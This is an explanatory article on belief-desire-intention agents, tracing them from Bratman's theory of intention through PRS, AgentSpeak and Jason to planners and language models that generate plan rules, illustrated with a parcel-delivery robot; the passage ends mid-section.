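# Language models as planners and perception modules in belief-desire-intention agents

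## What is a belief-desire-intention agent?

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that keeps three kinds of record and uses them to decide what to do. Its beliefs are what it takes to be true of its surroundings. Its desires, or goals, are what it would bring about if it could, and its intentions are the goals it has committed to pursue. The terms come from everyday talk about people, but here they name data structures, which a programmer can print at any moment to see why the agent is acting as it is. Since the 1980s, engineers have built such agents to steer robots, diagnose faults in spacecraft systems and sequence aircraft for landing.

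Most BDI agents act by choosing among plans that a programmer wrote in advance. Researchers have recently begun to connect these agents to machine learning, and increasingly to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, Agiollo and Omicini (2025) estimate that dozens of new frameworks appear each year.

### Intention as commitment

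The design goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) against the view that intending something is just having the right combination of desires and beliefs. He argued that people settle on plans in advance, sometimes by picking one of several equally attractive options, and that the plan then guides their conduct in a way the desire alone did not. Intentions must also be consistent with one another, given what the person believes, while desires need not be. Someone who knows there is only time to play basketball or finish a paper today can reasonably want to do both, but it would be irrational to intend both. Bratman (1987) developed the idea into a book-length theory in which intentions are elements of partial plans.

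This was useful to computer scientists because any real agent, human or robot, takes time to deliberate, and the longer it deliberates, the likelier the world is to change in the meantime. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) objected that decision theory ignores this when it has an agent choose the option with the highest expected utility. Planning programs of the day mostly ignored it too, and computed as if the world would not change while they ran. Bratman and his colleagues proposed that an agent use its existing plans to reduce the thinking it has to do. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting need only work out how to get there. She can rule out options that clash with the meeting and take her attendance for granted when she plans the rest of the day.

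Plans save an agent effort only if they are fairly stable, so that the agent doesn't keep reconsidering them. They should also be partial, because working out details too early is often wasted effort. For example, a person can decide to buy a book before choosing which route to take to the shop or which card to pay with.

In the architecture that Bratman and colleagues sketched, each new option goes through a filter, a quick test of whether it fits the agent's existing plans. The agent normally discards an option that fails the test, unless it triggers an override, a condition the designer has marked as important enough to justify reconsidering those plans. Their example is a repair robot, Rosie, which sets out to replace the tube in a faulty video display and finds on arrival that the contrast is off. Turning it up costs so much less than a new tube that reconsidering is worthwhile. In another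 version, Rosie finds that the old tube is repairable, weighs repair against replacement at length, and chooses repair, which is slightly better, but not by enough to justify the time spent deliberating. A designer cannot tune the override to avoid both wasted deliberation and missed opportunities, because reducing one increases the other.

### From philosophy to software

Working software of this kind already existed. *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) described the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which controlled a mobile robot named Flakey at SRI International, a research institute in California. PRS had an interpreter that ran the system, a database of current beliefs, a set of goals, a set of ready-made procedures, and a stack of the procedures under way, which served as its intentions.

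Earlier robot planners generally computed a complete sequence of elementary actions before the robot moved. Georgeff and Lansky thought this hopeless for many tasks because much of the necessary information becomes available only along the way. For example, a driver heading to the airport learns which lane to take while on the road. A PRS procedure is therefore mostly a sequence of subgoals, and the system decides how to achieve each one only when it reaches it. Between steps, it can detect that something more urgent has come up.

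*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) gives engineering reasons for keeping separate records of beliefs, desires and intentions, using the example of a program that sequences aircraft for landing. The program cannot learn the wind field from a single reading, since only some aircraft report the wind, at some times and places, so it needs a store of beliefs that it updates as readings arrive. It also needs a record of its objectives, or desires, because it has several at once and they may conflict. Beliefs and desires would be enough if the program could recompute the best course of action whenever anything changed, but the aircraft keep flying while it computes. It also isn't safe to fix a schedule and follow it to the end regardless of what changes. The program therefore stores its current choice as an intention and reconsiders it only when something significant happens.

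Rao and Georgeff's agent runs in a loop. It reads a queue of events, generates options, selects some of them, adds these to its intentions, and executes an action if one is due. Then it collects new events from outside and drops the goals that have succeeded or become impossible. The full logical version of this loop can't run because it requires proofs that no program can compute, so Rao and Georgeff simplified it, as PRS had done. The simplified agent stores only simple facts about the present, not "either-or" or "if-then" statements. Its knowledge of how to achieve goals is stored as prepared plans. Each intention is a stack of these plans, with the plan for the overall task at the bottom and the plan for the current subtask on top.

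The cuts made the design practical. OASIS, the air-traffic system that Rao and Georgeff described, ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once and was on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. In an air-combat simulator, developers replaced FORTRAN rules for pilots' reasoning with plans, and the time to change a tactic fell from two months to less than a day. The designers reported this improvement themselves, from one project and without a controlled comparison, but their explanation that a programmer can add a plan without changing the others is believable.

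### AgentSpeak and the plan rule

In 1996 Rao distilled PRS and its relatives into a small programming language, AgentSpeak. Its main implementation is Jason, an interpreter built on Java. An AgentSpeak program consists largely of plan rules, and every plan rule has the same three parts:

```
triggering_event : context_condition <- body.
```

An event is a change that the agent may have to respond to. It occurs when the agent gains a belief (written with a `+`), loses one (`-`), or acquires a goal (`+!`). A plan rule's triggering event is the kind of change the programmer wrote the rule to handle. The context condition is what the agent must believe to use the rule now. The body is a list of steps, each typically an action in the world or a subgoal (marked with a `!`). All the agent's plan rules make up its plan library.

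These parts go back to PRS and its successors, where each plan had an "invocation condition" and a "precondition" before its body. Léveillé (2025) points out in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* that AgentSpeak itself has no mechanism for updating beliefs. Jason later added one that uses what the agent perceives.

### A robot that carries the post

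Suppose a robot carries parcels from a post room to a building's offices and laboratories. Seven plan rules are enough to start with. The labels after the `@` are only names, words that start with a capital letter are variables, and an underscore matches anything.

```
@r1 +request(Parcel, Room) : true
    <- !deliver(Parcel, Room).

@r2 +!deliver(Parcel, Room) : carrying(Parcel)
    <- !at(Room); put_down(Parcel).

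@r3 +!deliver(Parcel, Room) : not carrying(Parcel)
    <- !at(post_room); pick_up(Parcel); !deliver(Parcel, Room).

@r4 +!at(Place) : at(Place)
    <- true.

@r5 +!at(Place) : not at(Place) & not closed(Place)
    <- step_towards(Place); !at(Place).

@r6 +!at(Place) : not at(Place) & closed(Place)
    <- ring_bell(Place); .wait(5000); !at(Place).

@r7 +battery(low) : true
    <- .suspend(deliver(_, _)); !at(dock); charge;
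       .resume(deliver(_, _)).
```

The robot is standing in the post room when someone enters a request to take parcel 7 to the lab. The request reaches the agent as a percept, one item of input from sensors or messages. Jason compares the percepts with the belief base, finds a new one, adds the belief `request(p7, lab)` and posts an event for this addition. In the reasoning cycle that follows, the agent takes an event from the queue and looks for the relevant plan rules, those whose triggering event matches. It keeps the applicable ones, whose context condition holds, and picks one, which in Jason is by default the first in the program text. The chosen rule becomes a new intention or, if the event was a subgoal, goes on top of the intention that posted it. The agent then executes one step of one intention and starts the cycle again.

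| Cycle | Event | Relevant | Applicable | Step executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `+request(p7, lab)` | r1 | r1 | `!deliver(p7, lab)` |
| 2 | `+!deliver(p7, lab)` | r2, r3 | r3 | `!at(post_room)` |
| 3 | `+!at(post_room)` | r4, r5, r6 | r4 | nothing to do |
| 4 | none | | | `pick_up(p7)` |
| 5 | none | | | `!deliver(p7, lab)` |
| 6 | `+!deliver(p7, lab)` | r2, r3 | r2 | `!at(lab)` |
| 7 | `+!at(lab)` | r4, r5, r6 | r5 | `step_towards(lab)` |

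The table leaves out events for which the library has no rule, such as the new belief `carrying(p7)` after the robot picks up the parcel. The goal `deliver(p7, lab)` comes up twice and leads to different behaviour because the robot's beliefs change in between. By the seventh cycle, the intention is a stack of four rules: r1 at the bottom, then r3, r2 and r5.

Rule r5 sends the robot to the lab even though the agent does not know whether the door is open. The condition `not closed(lab)` means only that the agent does not believe the door is closed, and it cannot see the door from the post room. If the robot's sensors report a closed door when it arrives, the agent gains the belief `closed(lab)`. The next time the agent pursues the subgoal `!at(lab)`, r6 applies instead of r5, and the robot rings, waits five seconds and tries again, without the agent ever having drawn up a plan that included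 a closed door. If someone has opened the door in the meantime, the percept is gone, Jason deletes the belief, and r5 applies again.

### When the battery runs low

If the battery runs low while the robot is halfway along the corridor with the parcel, the percept becomes the belief `battery(low)`. The belief produces an event for which r7 is both relevant and applicable. Because this event is not a subgoal of the delivery, r7 starts a second intention beside the first. r7's first step suspends the delivery. The robot then drives to the dock, using r4, r5 and r6 as it would for any other place, charges, and resumes the delivery where it left off. It still believes that it is carrying the parcel, and the lab is still the destination. The robot can continue from the dock because `step_towards` works from any location. If r5 were a fixed list of left and right turns, the resumed plan would send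 the robot the wrong way.

The first step of r7, which suspends the delivery, is needed because Jason by default runs its intentions in turn, one step each. Without it, the robot would alternate between a step towards the lab and a step towards the dock until the battery died. Two delivery requests in quick succession would cause the same problem. Jason's standard cycle has no equivalent of the compatibility filter of Bratman and colleagues, so the programmer has to keep intentions from conflicting. Rule r7 does correspond to their override, but the programmer decided in advance that charging takes priority over the delivery, so the robot does not weigh the two itself. The programmer also overlooked requests that arrive during charging, each of which will start a new delivery that r7 has not suspended.

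The robot Flakey did much the same thing in 1987. Georgeff and Lansky imagined it as an astronaut's assistant on a space station, fetching a wrench when a warning light comes on for one of the station's jets. In the test, a person simulated the fault from a keyboard. Flakey stopped what it was doing, whether planning a route or driving down a hallway, and began to diagnose the fault using actual space shuttle procedures.

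An agent may also suspend an intention when there is no emergency. In *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning*, Georgeff and Ingrand applied PRS to the shuttle's thruster system, again on a simulator. When an astronaut moves a switch to close a valve, the indicator lags by about two seconds, during which the valve appears to be jammed. PRS formed separate intentions to check the suspicious readings, then suspended those intentions instead of raising the alarm at once. It resumed the intention to check for a jammed valve when the switch and indicator agreed, or after ten seconds, and notified the crew only if the fault was still there.

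A robot may also have to abandon a delivery, and Rao and Georgeff distinguish degrees of commitment. A blindly committed agent keeps its intention by rejecting every new belief or desire that clashes with it. A single-minded agent accepts new beliefs and drops the intention if, for example, it learns that the lab has moved to another building. An open-minded agent also drops the intention when it loses the underlying desire, such as when the sender no longer wants the parcel delivered. The scheduling agent in OASIS was single-minded. It kept to a landing sequence until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could make its assigned time. It did not recalculate when the wind shifted if every aircraft could still land on schedule. Rao and Georgeff did not think any one of these strategies was right for every purpose, so they left the choice to the user.

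### Goals that are only names

To a human reader, `!deliver(p7, lab)` means that parcel 7 should end up in the lab, but the Jason interpreter attaches no such meaning to it. The interpreter matches `deliver` and its two arguments against the triggering events in the plan library, runs the body of a rule that fits, and counts the goal as achieved when the body finishes. If the parcel slid off the tray in the corridor and `put_down` reported no error, the interpreter would still count the goal as achieved. Replacing the name `deliver` with an arbitrary word throughout the program would not change the robot's behaviour.

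A goal of this sort is procedural, meaning that it names something to do, much as a subroutine's name does. A declarative goal describes a state, such as "parcel 7 is in the lab", which the agent can compare with its beliefs to check whether the state holds. The subgoal `!at(Place)` in the example is nearly declarative, but only because the programmer wrote r4 to end the search when the belief `at(Place)` is present, and r5 and r6 to post the goal again until then. This style is optional in AgentSpeak.

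Procedural goals let an agent look up a rule by name, which is fast. Working out how to reach a described state requires search, which can take longer than the situation allows. Many tasks are also not a matter of reaching a state. Georgeff and Lansky made PRS goals represent behaviour over a period of time, so a programmer could ask for a walk from one point to another, or for some condition to stay true throughout.

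A program outside the agent cannot determine from a goal's name what would count as success. Classical planning, which computes a sequence of actions from a formal model of what each action requires and changes, needs the desired state spelled out. So does Léveillé's tool, which generates AgentSpeak plans automatically. In his test game, two agents have to mine a treasure together, and the tool can look for a strategy because the goal is a logical formula about where the agents stand and whether they have taken the treasure. The tool could not start from the word `deliver` alone, but a language model can, because it was trained on many texts containing the word and will guess what a delivery normally involves.

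### Where a language model can enter

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of numerical settings learned from large amounts of text. Given a piece of text, called the prompt, it computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. The software around it picks one, appends it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Since the pick usually involves chance, the same prompt can yield different answers. The answer can be a letter, a summary or an AgentSpeak plan rule. Unlike the post robot, the network has no belief base or plan library that a programmer could read.

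Many recent systems use the language model to make nearly all of the agent's decisions and do without explicit beliefs and intentions. Agiollo and Omicini call this "eliminativism", a term they borrow from Ricci and colleagues, and consider it a dangerous trend because it discards the concepts that let engineers design an agent properly. Their survey groups existing work by whether a learned component serves the BDI agent's beliefs, desires, intentions or actions.

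In an agent like the post robot, the two most important places for a learned component are perception and planning. The rules above assume that something has already turned the camera's picture of a door into the symbol `closed(lab)`. A learned component can produce such symbols for the belief base, either from pictures or from a handwritten note on the door asking people to leave parcels at number 12. In planning, Jason by default treats a goal as failed when no rule is applicable. A language model could instead write the missing rule, either at that moment or before the robot leaves the post room, and the agent would then select and execute it through the same cycle as r1 to r7.

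## Where does such an agent get its knowledge, and why is that a weakness?

Almost everything the post robot can do comes from code a programmer wrote beforehand. The bodies of r1 to r7 are procedures for driving somewhere, delivering a parcel or charging the battery. The context conditions specify when each procedure is worth using. The code that translates sensor readings into symbols such as `battery(low)` also contains knowledge, since somebody chose the voltage below which a battery counts as low. These three kinds of knowledge fail in different ways when something happens that the programmer did not think of.

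### When something unforeseen happens

The most obvious failure is a missing procedure. *A Formal Approach to Embedding First-Principles Planning in BDI Agent Systems* (Xu, Bauters and colleagues, 2018) describes a household robot that sweeps, watches for burglars and plays music. While it is working in the lounge, a clothes rack may fall over, something may block a door to the hall, or water may overflow in a bathroom. A designer could write a rule for any one of these events but can't be expected to foresee them all.

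The post robot has the same problem if the building's managers put an electronic lock on the lab. Suppose the programmer adds a special version of r2 for the lab, in which the robot first drives to the hall outside and then pursues a new subgoal, `!enter(lab)`. There is one rule for it:

```
@r8 +!enter(Room) : unlocked(Room)
    <- drive_in(Room).
```

The lock is off during working hours, so this works for weeks. Then one evening the robot arrives late and the lock is on. Rule r8 is relevant, but its context condition is false, and the library has no other rule for `!enter`.

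*Planning in BDI agents* (Meneguzzi and De Silva, 2013), a survey of attempts to combine such agents with planning algorithms, describes what a typical interpreter does when no rule applies to an event. If the event is only a new belief, nothing happens. If it is a goal to achieve, the interpreter removes the intention and posts a new event, `-!enter(lab)`, to record the failure. In Jason, the programmer can write rules for that event or arrange for the agent to try alternatives, but she has to think of these procedures in advance too. Without them, the robot abandons the delivery and stays in the hall with parcel 7 on its tray.

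A context condition can also be too broad. Rule r6, for example, applies to any closed door, so if the person in the office is on holiday, the robot will ring until its battery runs low, recharge, and then resume ringing. Padgham and Singh say in *Situational Preferences for BDI Plans* that programmers also often make a context condition too narrow, to ensure that the agent selects some other, preferred plan. For example, a programmer might write a rule for leaving parcels with a neighbour and restrict it to people on a list of absentees, so that it never competes with ringing the bell. The rule is then unavailable when someone is in the building but can't hear the bell, although it would have been a good back-up. Padgham and Singh propose that the programmer state separately what makes a plan more or less desirable.

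Errors in perception are worse because the interpreter may have nothing to react to. If an office has a glass door and the image-processing code doesn't detect it, the agent never gains the belief that the door is closed. The condition `not closed(Place)` is then true, so r5 applies and the robot drives into the glass. Meneguzzi and De Silva note that virtually all BDI interpreters assume that the events an agent perceives include everything relevant. The hospital robots in *A Multi-Robot Architecture for Continuous Planning and Execution using BDI Agents* (Tavares da Silva, Santos and colleagues, 2026), which are programmed in Jason, rely on the same assumption. Their rule for driving to a room requires `not low_battery`, so a broken battery sensor that reports nothing has the same effect as a full battery.

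### A small action model, worked by hand

The robot in the hall could in fact get into the lab. A key card hangs at the reception desk, and a robot that can pick up parcels can presumably pick up a card. No rule in the library combines these facts, but a classical planner can do so if someone gives it an action model. In STRIPS, a planning language from 1971 that Meneguzzi and De Silva use in their survey, a state is a set of facts. Each action has a precondition, which is a set of facts that must hold for the action to be possible, a list of facts that it deletes and a list that it adds. Performing an action changes the state as follows:

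```
new state = (old state - deleted facts) + added facts
```

Three actions are enough for the locked lab:

| Action | Precondition | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| `go(X, Y)` | `at(X)`, `joined(X, Y)` | `at(X)` | `at(Y)` |
| `take_card` | `at(desk)`, `card_on_hook` | `card_on_hook` | `has_card` |
| `swipe(lab)` | `at(hall)`, `has_card` | `locked(lab)` | `unlocked(lab)` |

The goal is any state that contains `unlocked(lab)`. The simplest planning method, forward search, lists the actions that are possible in the current state, tries one of them, and repeats this from the state that results. It backs up when it reaches a dead end or a state it has already visited. Leaving out the permanent facts `joined(hall, desk)` and `joined(desk, hall)`, the successful path looks like this:

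| State | Possible actions | Action taken |
|---|---|---|
| `at(hall)`, `card_on_hook`, `locked(lab)` | `go(hall, desk)` | `go(hall, desk)` |
| `at(desk)`, `card_on_hook`, `locked(lab)` | `go(desk, hall)`, `take_card` | `take_card` |
| `at(desk)`, `has_card`, `locked(lab)` | `go(desk, hall)` | `go(desk, hall)` |
| `at(hall)`, `has_card`, `locked(lab)` | `go(hall, desk)`, `swipe(lab)` | `swipe(lab)` |
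| `at(hall)`, `has_card`, `unlocked(lab)` | goal reached | |

If the starting facts are true and the action model is correct, these four actions will unlock the door. Anyone can check this by adding and deleting facts line by line, without knowing how the planner found the sequence. A complete search is also useful when it finds no plan. If the card is missing from its hook, the robot can reach only two states, one in the hall and one at the desk. Once the planner has tried both, it has shown that no sequence of these actions opens the lab, and the agent can call for help.

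The weakness is that someone has to write the model and get it right. Every pair of connected places needs a `joined` fact. The model leaves out the possibility that the card has expired or that the receptionist locks it away in the evening, so the guarantee does not cover these cases. The goal also does not require the robot to bring the card back. The programmer also has to describe actions in a form the planner can use, which is awkward for `step_towards` because its effect depends on where the robot is.

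The search can also take a lot of computation. Six yes-or-no facts can change in this example, which makes 64 combinations, although the robot can reach only six of them. Each additional fact doubles the total. Designers of agent languages long avoided planning for this reason and relied on plan libraries instead.

### When should the agent call a planner?

Most designs treat the planner as a last resort. Xu, Lumley and colleagues, in *A Practical Operational Semantics for Classical Planning in BDI Agents* (2024), define three occasions for calling it. First, an action may be impossible because its precondition is false, with no back-up plan left to try. The planner then tries to make that precondition true. Second, a goal may have relevant rules but no applicable ones, as with `!enter(lab)`. The planner then tries to make the context condition of one of these rules true, by default the first.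 Third, a programmer can write a planning call directly into the body of a rule and specify the goal state.

Although `enter` is only a name, the treatment of inapplicable rules cleverly works around this, because the software can still read r8's context condition, `unlocked(lab)`. The planner therefore only has to make that condition true so that the programmer's own procedure can take over.

This doesn't always produce a sensible result. If r6 were the only rule for reaching a room and the door were open, the planner's goal would include a closed door, so a robot that can shut doors might shut this one to ring the bell. Xu and colleagues suggest looking for the closest achievable context condition instead of taking the first, but they leave this to future work.

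When the agent calls the planner, the software writes the agent's current beliefs and the goal state into a file in PDDL, the standard language for classical planning problems. A second file describes the actions, which rarely change, so the software can prepare it in advance. In offline mode, the planner returns a complete sequence of actions, which replaces the planning call in the intention. The agent executes the sequence step by step, then resumes the rule that had been stuck. In online mode, the planner returns one action at a time, and the agent performs it and calls the planner again with its updated beliefs. Online mode suits surroundings that change. If someone unlocks the lab while the robot is on its way to the desk, an online agent that learns of it can stop, whereas an offline agent will still fetch the card.

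Each planning call has a condition for success and a condition for giving up. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a rescue robot at a collapsed bridge tries to clear a path and gives up if its battery runs low. When the agent calls the planner automatically, the default condition for giving up never becomes true, although an implementer can substitute another, such as a time limit. If the planner finds no plan, the call fails and the agent uses its ordinary failure handling.

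Xu and colleagues also proved that at least one rule of their semantics applies whatever happens around a planning call, so the agent can't get stuck on a case the designers overlooked. The proof doesn't limit how long the planner takes, and their tests didn't measure planning time. They built the connection for Jason and one other BDI platform and timed the exchange of information on a laptop, using randomly generated beliefs and plans. Writing out a problem with up to 1,000 facts took less than 35 milliseconds, and loading a plan of up to 100 actions took around one millisecond. The connection itself therefore adds little delay, but they did not test whether agents with a planner achieve more of their goals.

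An older simulation suggests that the answer depends on how fast the agent can plan. Meneguzzi and De Silva summarise a 2006 study in which Dekker and de Silva had a team of 21 agents pick up 100 objects on a grid with obstacles. The team generally finished fastest when its agents planned as little as the program allowed, but longer planning became worthwhile when the agents could take more planning steps per unit of time.

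Earlier systems required slightly different knowledge. Propice-plan, from 1999, used the agent's own plan rules as the planner's actions, so the programmer had to annotate every rule with its expected effects. AgentSpeak(PL), from 2007, needed either similar annotations or a description of each action. Its plan library ended with a fallback rule that called the planner only after everything else had failed.

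### Breaking tasks into smaller tasks

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning usually involves less searching, because the programmer writes methods for breaking tasks into smaller tasks. Each method has a condition for when it may be used. The planner replaces tasks with subtasks until only actions remain, and tries another method if it gets stuck.

This is very close to how an AgentSpeak program works, with methods in place of plan rules and method preconditions in place of context conditions. The main difference is that an HTN planner plans the whole task before the agent acts, while an ordinary BDI agent picks a rule and starts acting on it. In 2004, De Silva and Padgham compared the two types using only one system of each, so their result may not generalise. As problems grew in a static environment, the BDI system's running time increased linearly and the HTN planner's polynomially.

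The extra time can be worth it if mistakes are costly or irreversible. Meneguzzi and De Silva give the example of an agent that books a holiday and picks the cheapest flight, which lands at a remote airport. The taxi to the hotel is so expensive that the agent can no longer afford the room. An agent that looks ahead can foresee this and book the more expensive flight. The language CANPlan adds this lookahead to a BDI agent by treating its plan library as a set of HTN methods. It helps the agent choose between existing plans but cannot create new ones. If the post robot already believed that the lab was locked, CANPlan could save it a wasted trip, but parcel 7 would still be in the post room.

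An HTN planner with its own set of methods can still assemble a new sequence of actions for a BDI agent, as in the hospital system of Tavares da Silva and colleagues. In their simulation, patrol robots inspect rooms and other robots disinfect them. A robot with a low battery handles the problem itself with a Jason rule. If a room is too dirty to disinfect, a central coordinator calls the planner, translates the new plan into Jason and restarts the mission.

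Tavares da Silva and colleagues ran each version of the system 30 times at each of five probabilities of a problem occurring, from 0 to 100%. Robots with BDI rules but no replanning completed fewer than 40% of their missions. With replanning, they completed close to 80%. A version with replanning but no BDI agents did slightly better, which the researchers attribute mainly to errors in the simulation. However, the BDI rules reduced the number of calls to the planner and the total running time.

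The researchers describe the dirty room as an unknown failure, in contrast to the low battery, but it was unknown only to the robots. A human system integrator had written both the planning model and the initial Jason code, and the planner could add cleaning to the plan only because the model included it.

### Learning when a plan works

A planner does not correct a context condition that is wrong. Singh and colleagues proposed in 2010 that the agent learn from experience when each plan works. As Meneguzzi and De Silva describe the method, each time the agent runs a plan, it records selected facts about the surroundings, the details of the goal, and whether the plan succeeded. From these records it builds a decision tree for each plan, which estimates the plan's chance of success in a given situation. The agent then chooses between plans at random, weighted by these estimates.

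The programmer no longer has to get the context condition exactly right, but she still has to write the plans and decide which facts might matter. The agent also needs many trials, and many of them fail, as when the post robot rings at an empty office. If a plan has three subgoals and there are three ways to achieve each, it can run in 27 different ways, and the outcome of each may depend on the situation. A success rate based on four attempts is unreliable, so the method includes a measure of confidence that rises as the agent tries more of the possible combinations.

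The agent's learned knowledge can also become outdated. *Integrating Learning into a BDI Agent for Environments with Changing Dynamics*, by Singh, Sardina and colleagues, presents a confidence measure that lets the agent rely less on past experience when circumstances change, and learn again. They demonstrated it on an energy management controller.

Another approach is to calculate a policy, which specifies the best action in every possible state. This requires the probability of each outcome of each action and a numerical reward for reaching good states. BDI agents normally don't have these probabilities, so the probabilities have to come from expert estimates or, again, from many trials. Schut and colleagues compared policies with BDI agents in Tileworld, a simple simulated test environment. They concluded that an optimal policy earns more reward than a BDI agent, but only in worlds small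 enough for a computer to solve.

### A plan for every state of knowledge

Léveillé avoids both trials and planning during execution by generating all the plans beforehand. His tool, ATLantis, uses model checking, the exhaustive automatic search of a system's possible runs. Formulas in alternating-time temporal logic express what a group of agents can achieve regardless of what everyone else does. In the treasure game, the formula means that the two agents have a strategy for reaching the treasure and then taking it. The model checker MCMAS tests whether the formula is true and, if so, returns a strategy. ATLantis turns this strategy into the body of an AgentSpeak plan.

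A plan's context condition comes from what the agent knows at the start. ATLantis runs the model checker once for each possible combination of knowledge and uncertainty, which gave 11,025 plans for one agent on a grid of four rows and three columns. Four rows allow 15 non-empty sets of rows where an agent might be, and three columns allow seven such sets, so with two agents to locate there are 15 × 7 × 15 × 7 = 11,025 combinations. During the game, the agent drops its current plan after each new perception and selects the one that matches its updated knowledge.

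ATLantis generated the plans for this game in just under five minutes, but Léveillé hasn't tried it on anything larger. By the same arithmetic, a ten-by-ten grid would need about a trillion plans.

The method also needs a person to write a correct model of the game, including how every action changes the situation. In this model, each combination of actions must have only one outcome. MCMAS allows only one agent to be uncertain, so the other must be modelled as knowing everything.

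Even with a correct model, the guarantee is weaker than the term "model checking" might suggest. The formula can count as true even if the right action differs between two situations that the agent can't tell apart. If the checker finds no strategy for the full range of possibilities, ATLantis looks for a strategy it found earlier for particular values within that range. The strategies can also be inefficient. In the demonstration, one agent's plan began with a move to the right that left it where it was.

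### Who vouches for the knowledge?

All these methods start from symbols, so none of them would have detected the glass door. Two useful questions about any newer method are which of the three kinds of knowledge it supplies (procedures, conditions of use or the translation of sensor data) and what reason there is to trust that knowledge. A classical plan works if its action model is right, so trusting the plan means trusting the model's author, while the evidence for a learned context condition is a record of trials.

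A language model can write a plan rule without an action model, but nobody has confirmed that its rules, or the symbols from a learned perception module, are correct. For example, a language model might well generate a plan that includes fetching a key card from reception, since many buildings keep one there, but nobody has confirmed that this building does.

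## How can a language model write plans for the agent while it runs?

A language model can write a plan the agent lacks if other software describes the agent's situation to it and converts its answer into plan rules. In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues (2025) call this software a plan generation procedure. It takes a goal and returns one or more plan rules, at least one of which must handle that goal. The agent adds the rules to its plan library and uses them like any others.

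The procedure uses the names of goals and actions instead of the action model that a classical planner needs. Programmers usually choose these names so that a human reader will understand them.

Ciatto and colleagues built a prototype in JaKtA, which lets programmers define BDI agents within Kotlin, a general-purpose programming language. Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2024) introduced JaKtA in *Blending BDI Agents with Object-Oriented and Functional Programming with JaKtA*. Battistini, a member of the team that built the prototype, describes it in more detail and reports a larger test of it in a master's thesis also called *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (2025).

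### A robot looking for home

The running example in both works is a robot on a grid of square cells. The action `move(Direction)` takes it to any of the eight neighbouring cells unless an obstacle or the edge of the grid blocks it. The robot perceives only its own cell and the eight around it, through beliefs such as `free(north)`, `obstacle(south)` and `there_is(box, north_east)`. It has the goal `!reach(home)` but no plan rules. Because home is out of sight and the robot does not know its location, a classical planner could not compute a route.

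The plan generation procedure first writes a prompt. Part of the prompt describes the agent's current situation. It gives the goal and its meaning, the agent's current beliefs, goals and plans, and the vocabulary of goals, beliefs and actions the agent could use. The vocabulary is necessary because current beliefs cover only what is true now. A robot with no obstacle beside it has no `obstacle` belief, so the prompt must list that belief in the vocabulary for the model to write a rule that checks for it.

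The rest of the prompt can stay the same between calls. It includes an explanation of what a BDI agent is, an instruction to act as one, the structure of a plan rule, and the format for the answer. It also includes general advice, such as breaking the task into smaller ones and reusing known goals.

In Battistini's test, the full prompt for the grid was 1,041 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). A robot with thousands of beliefs would need a far longer prompt, so the prototype lets the programmer filter what it includes. By default, the filter leaves out rules for handling failures, including the internal rule that calls the procedure, because they might confuse the model.

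### From the answer to plan rules

An ordinary parser has to be able to read the model's answer. Since AgentSpeak programs are rare in the text that language models learn from, the prototype asks for YAML, a common format for configuration files. A rule for stepping onto an object in a neighbouring cell would look like this:

```
EVENT: achieve reach(Object)
CONDITIONS:
  - there_is(Object, Direction)
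OPERATIONS:
  - execute move(Direction)
```

The three headings correspond to the triggering event, context condition and body of an AgentSpeak rule. The word before each operation determines how the interpreter treats it. For example, `execute` marks an action, `achieve` marks a subgoal, and `add` and `remove` change the agent's beliefs. The model also has to list and explain any goals and beliefs it invents, and the procedure adds these to the vocabulary. If the parser finds nothing it can use, plan generation and the goal both fail.

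Ciatto and colleagues give an example of what a good answer would contain. In the notation of the post robot, it consists of three rules:

```
@p1 +!reach(Obj) : there_is(Obj, here)
    <- true.

@p2 +!reach(Obj) : there_is(Obj, Dir)
    <- move(Dir).

@p3 +!reach(Obj) : not there_is(Obj, _)
    <- ?random_free_dir(Dir); move(Dir); !reach(Obj).
```

If the robot is already at the object, p1 applies and there is nothing to do. If the object is in a neighbouring cell, p2 moves the robot there. Otherwise, p3 moves it one step in some free direction, and the robot pursues the goal again. Because the rules contain the variable `Obj` instead of the word `home`, they would also work for finding a box.

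The question mark in p3 indicates a test goal, which asks for information. In this case it asks for a value of `Dir`. The agent has no belief or rule called `random_free_dir`, because the model made up the name. The agent therefore calls the procedure again before it executes p3, this time for the new goal, and gets a fourth rule:

```
@p4 +?random_free_dir(Dir) : free(Dir) & Dir \== here
    <- true.
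```

It now has everything it needs to set off.

### What the model may invent

Ciatto and colleagues require that no two generated rules share both a triggering event and a context condition. The rules should use the agent's existing goals and beliefs where these help, but may introduce new ones, such as `random_free_dir`. They may use only actions the agent already has.

The ban on new actions is the strictest constraint, and it seems unavoidable. An action is a call to existing software or hardware, so nothing the model writes can create one. The model can introduce a new goal, however, because the agent can obtain rules for it later. At the locked lab, for example, a key card would not help the post robot, which has no action for swiping one. With the robot's existing actions, the model's best option might be a rule to ring the bell and wait for someone to open the door.

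New beliefs need more care than new goals. If a rule depends on the belief `visited(Place)`, for instance, but no sensor reports it and no other rule adds it, the rule's condition will never be true. Battistini reproduces one answer from DeepSeek V3 that introduced a belief of this kind and a goal called `explore` but used neither, although the prompt required the model to use everything it invented.

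The same answer shows that a known action can be a bad choice. Its rule for a robot that has arrived home executes `stop()`, which shuts down the agent. This did no harm on the grid, where the robot had nothing else to do, but a post robot that shut down after its first delivery could not respond to further requests.

The prototype satisfies the constraint on duplicates because a new rule replaces any existing rule with the same event and condition. It relies on an instruction in the prompt for the ban on new actions. If the model's plan includes a new action anyway, the interpreter can report the missing action only when it tries to execute that step.

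### Does the robot really choose at random?

The name `random_free_dir` suggests that p4 picks a direction at random. Under AgentSpeak's usual rules, it does not.

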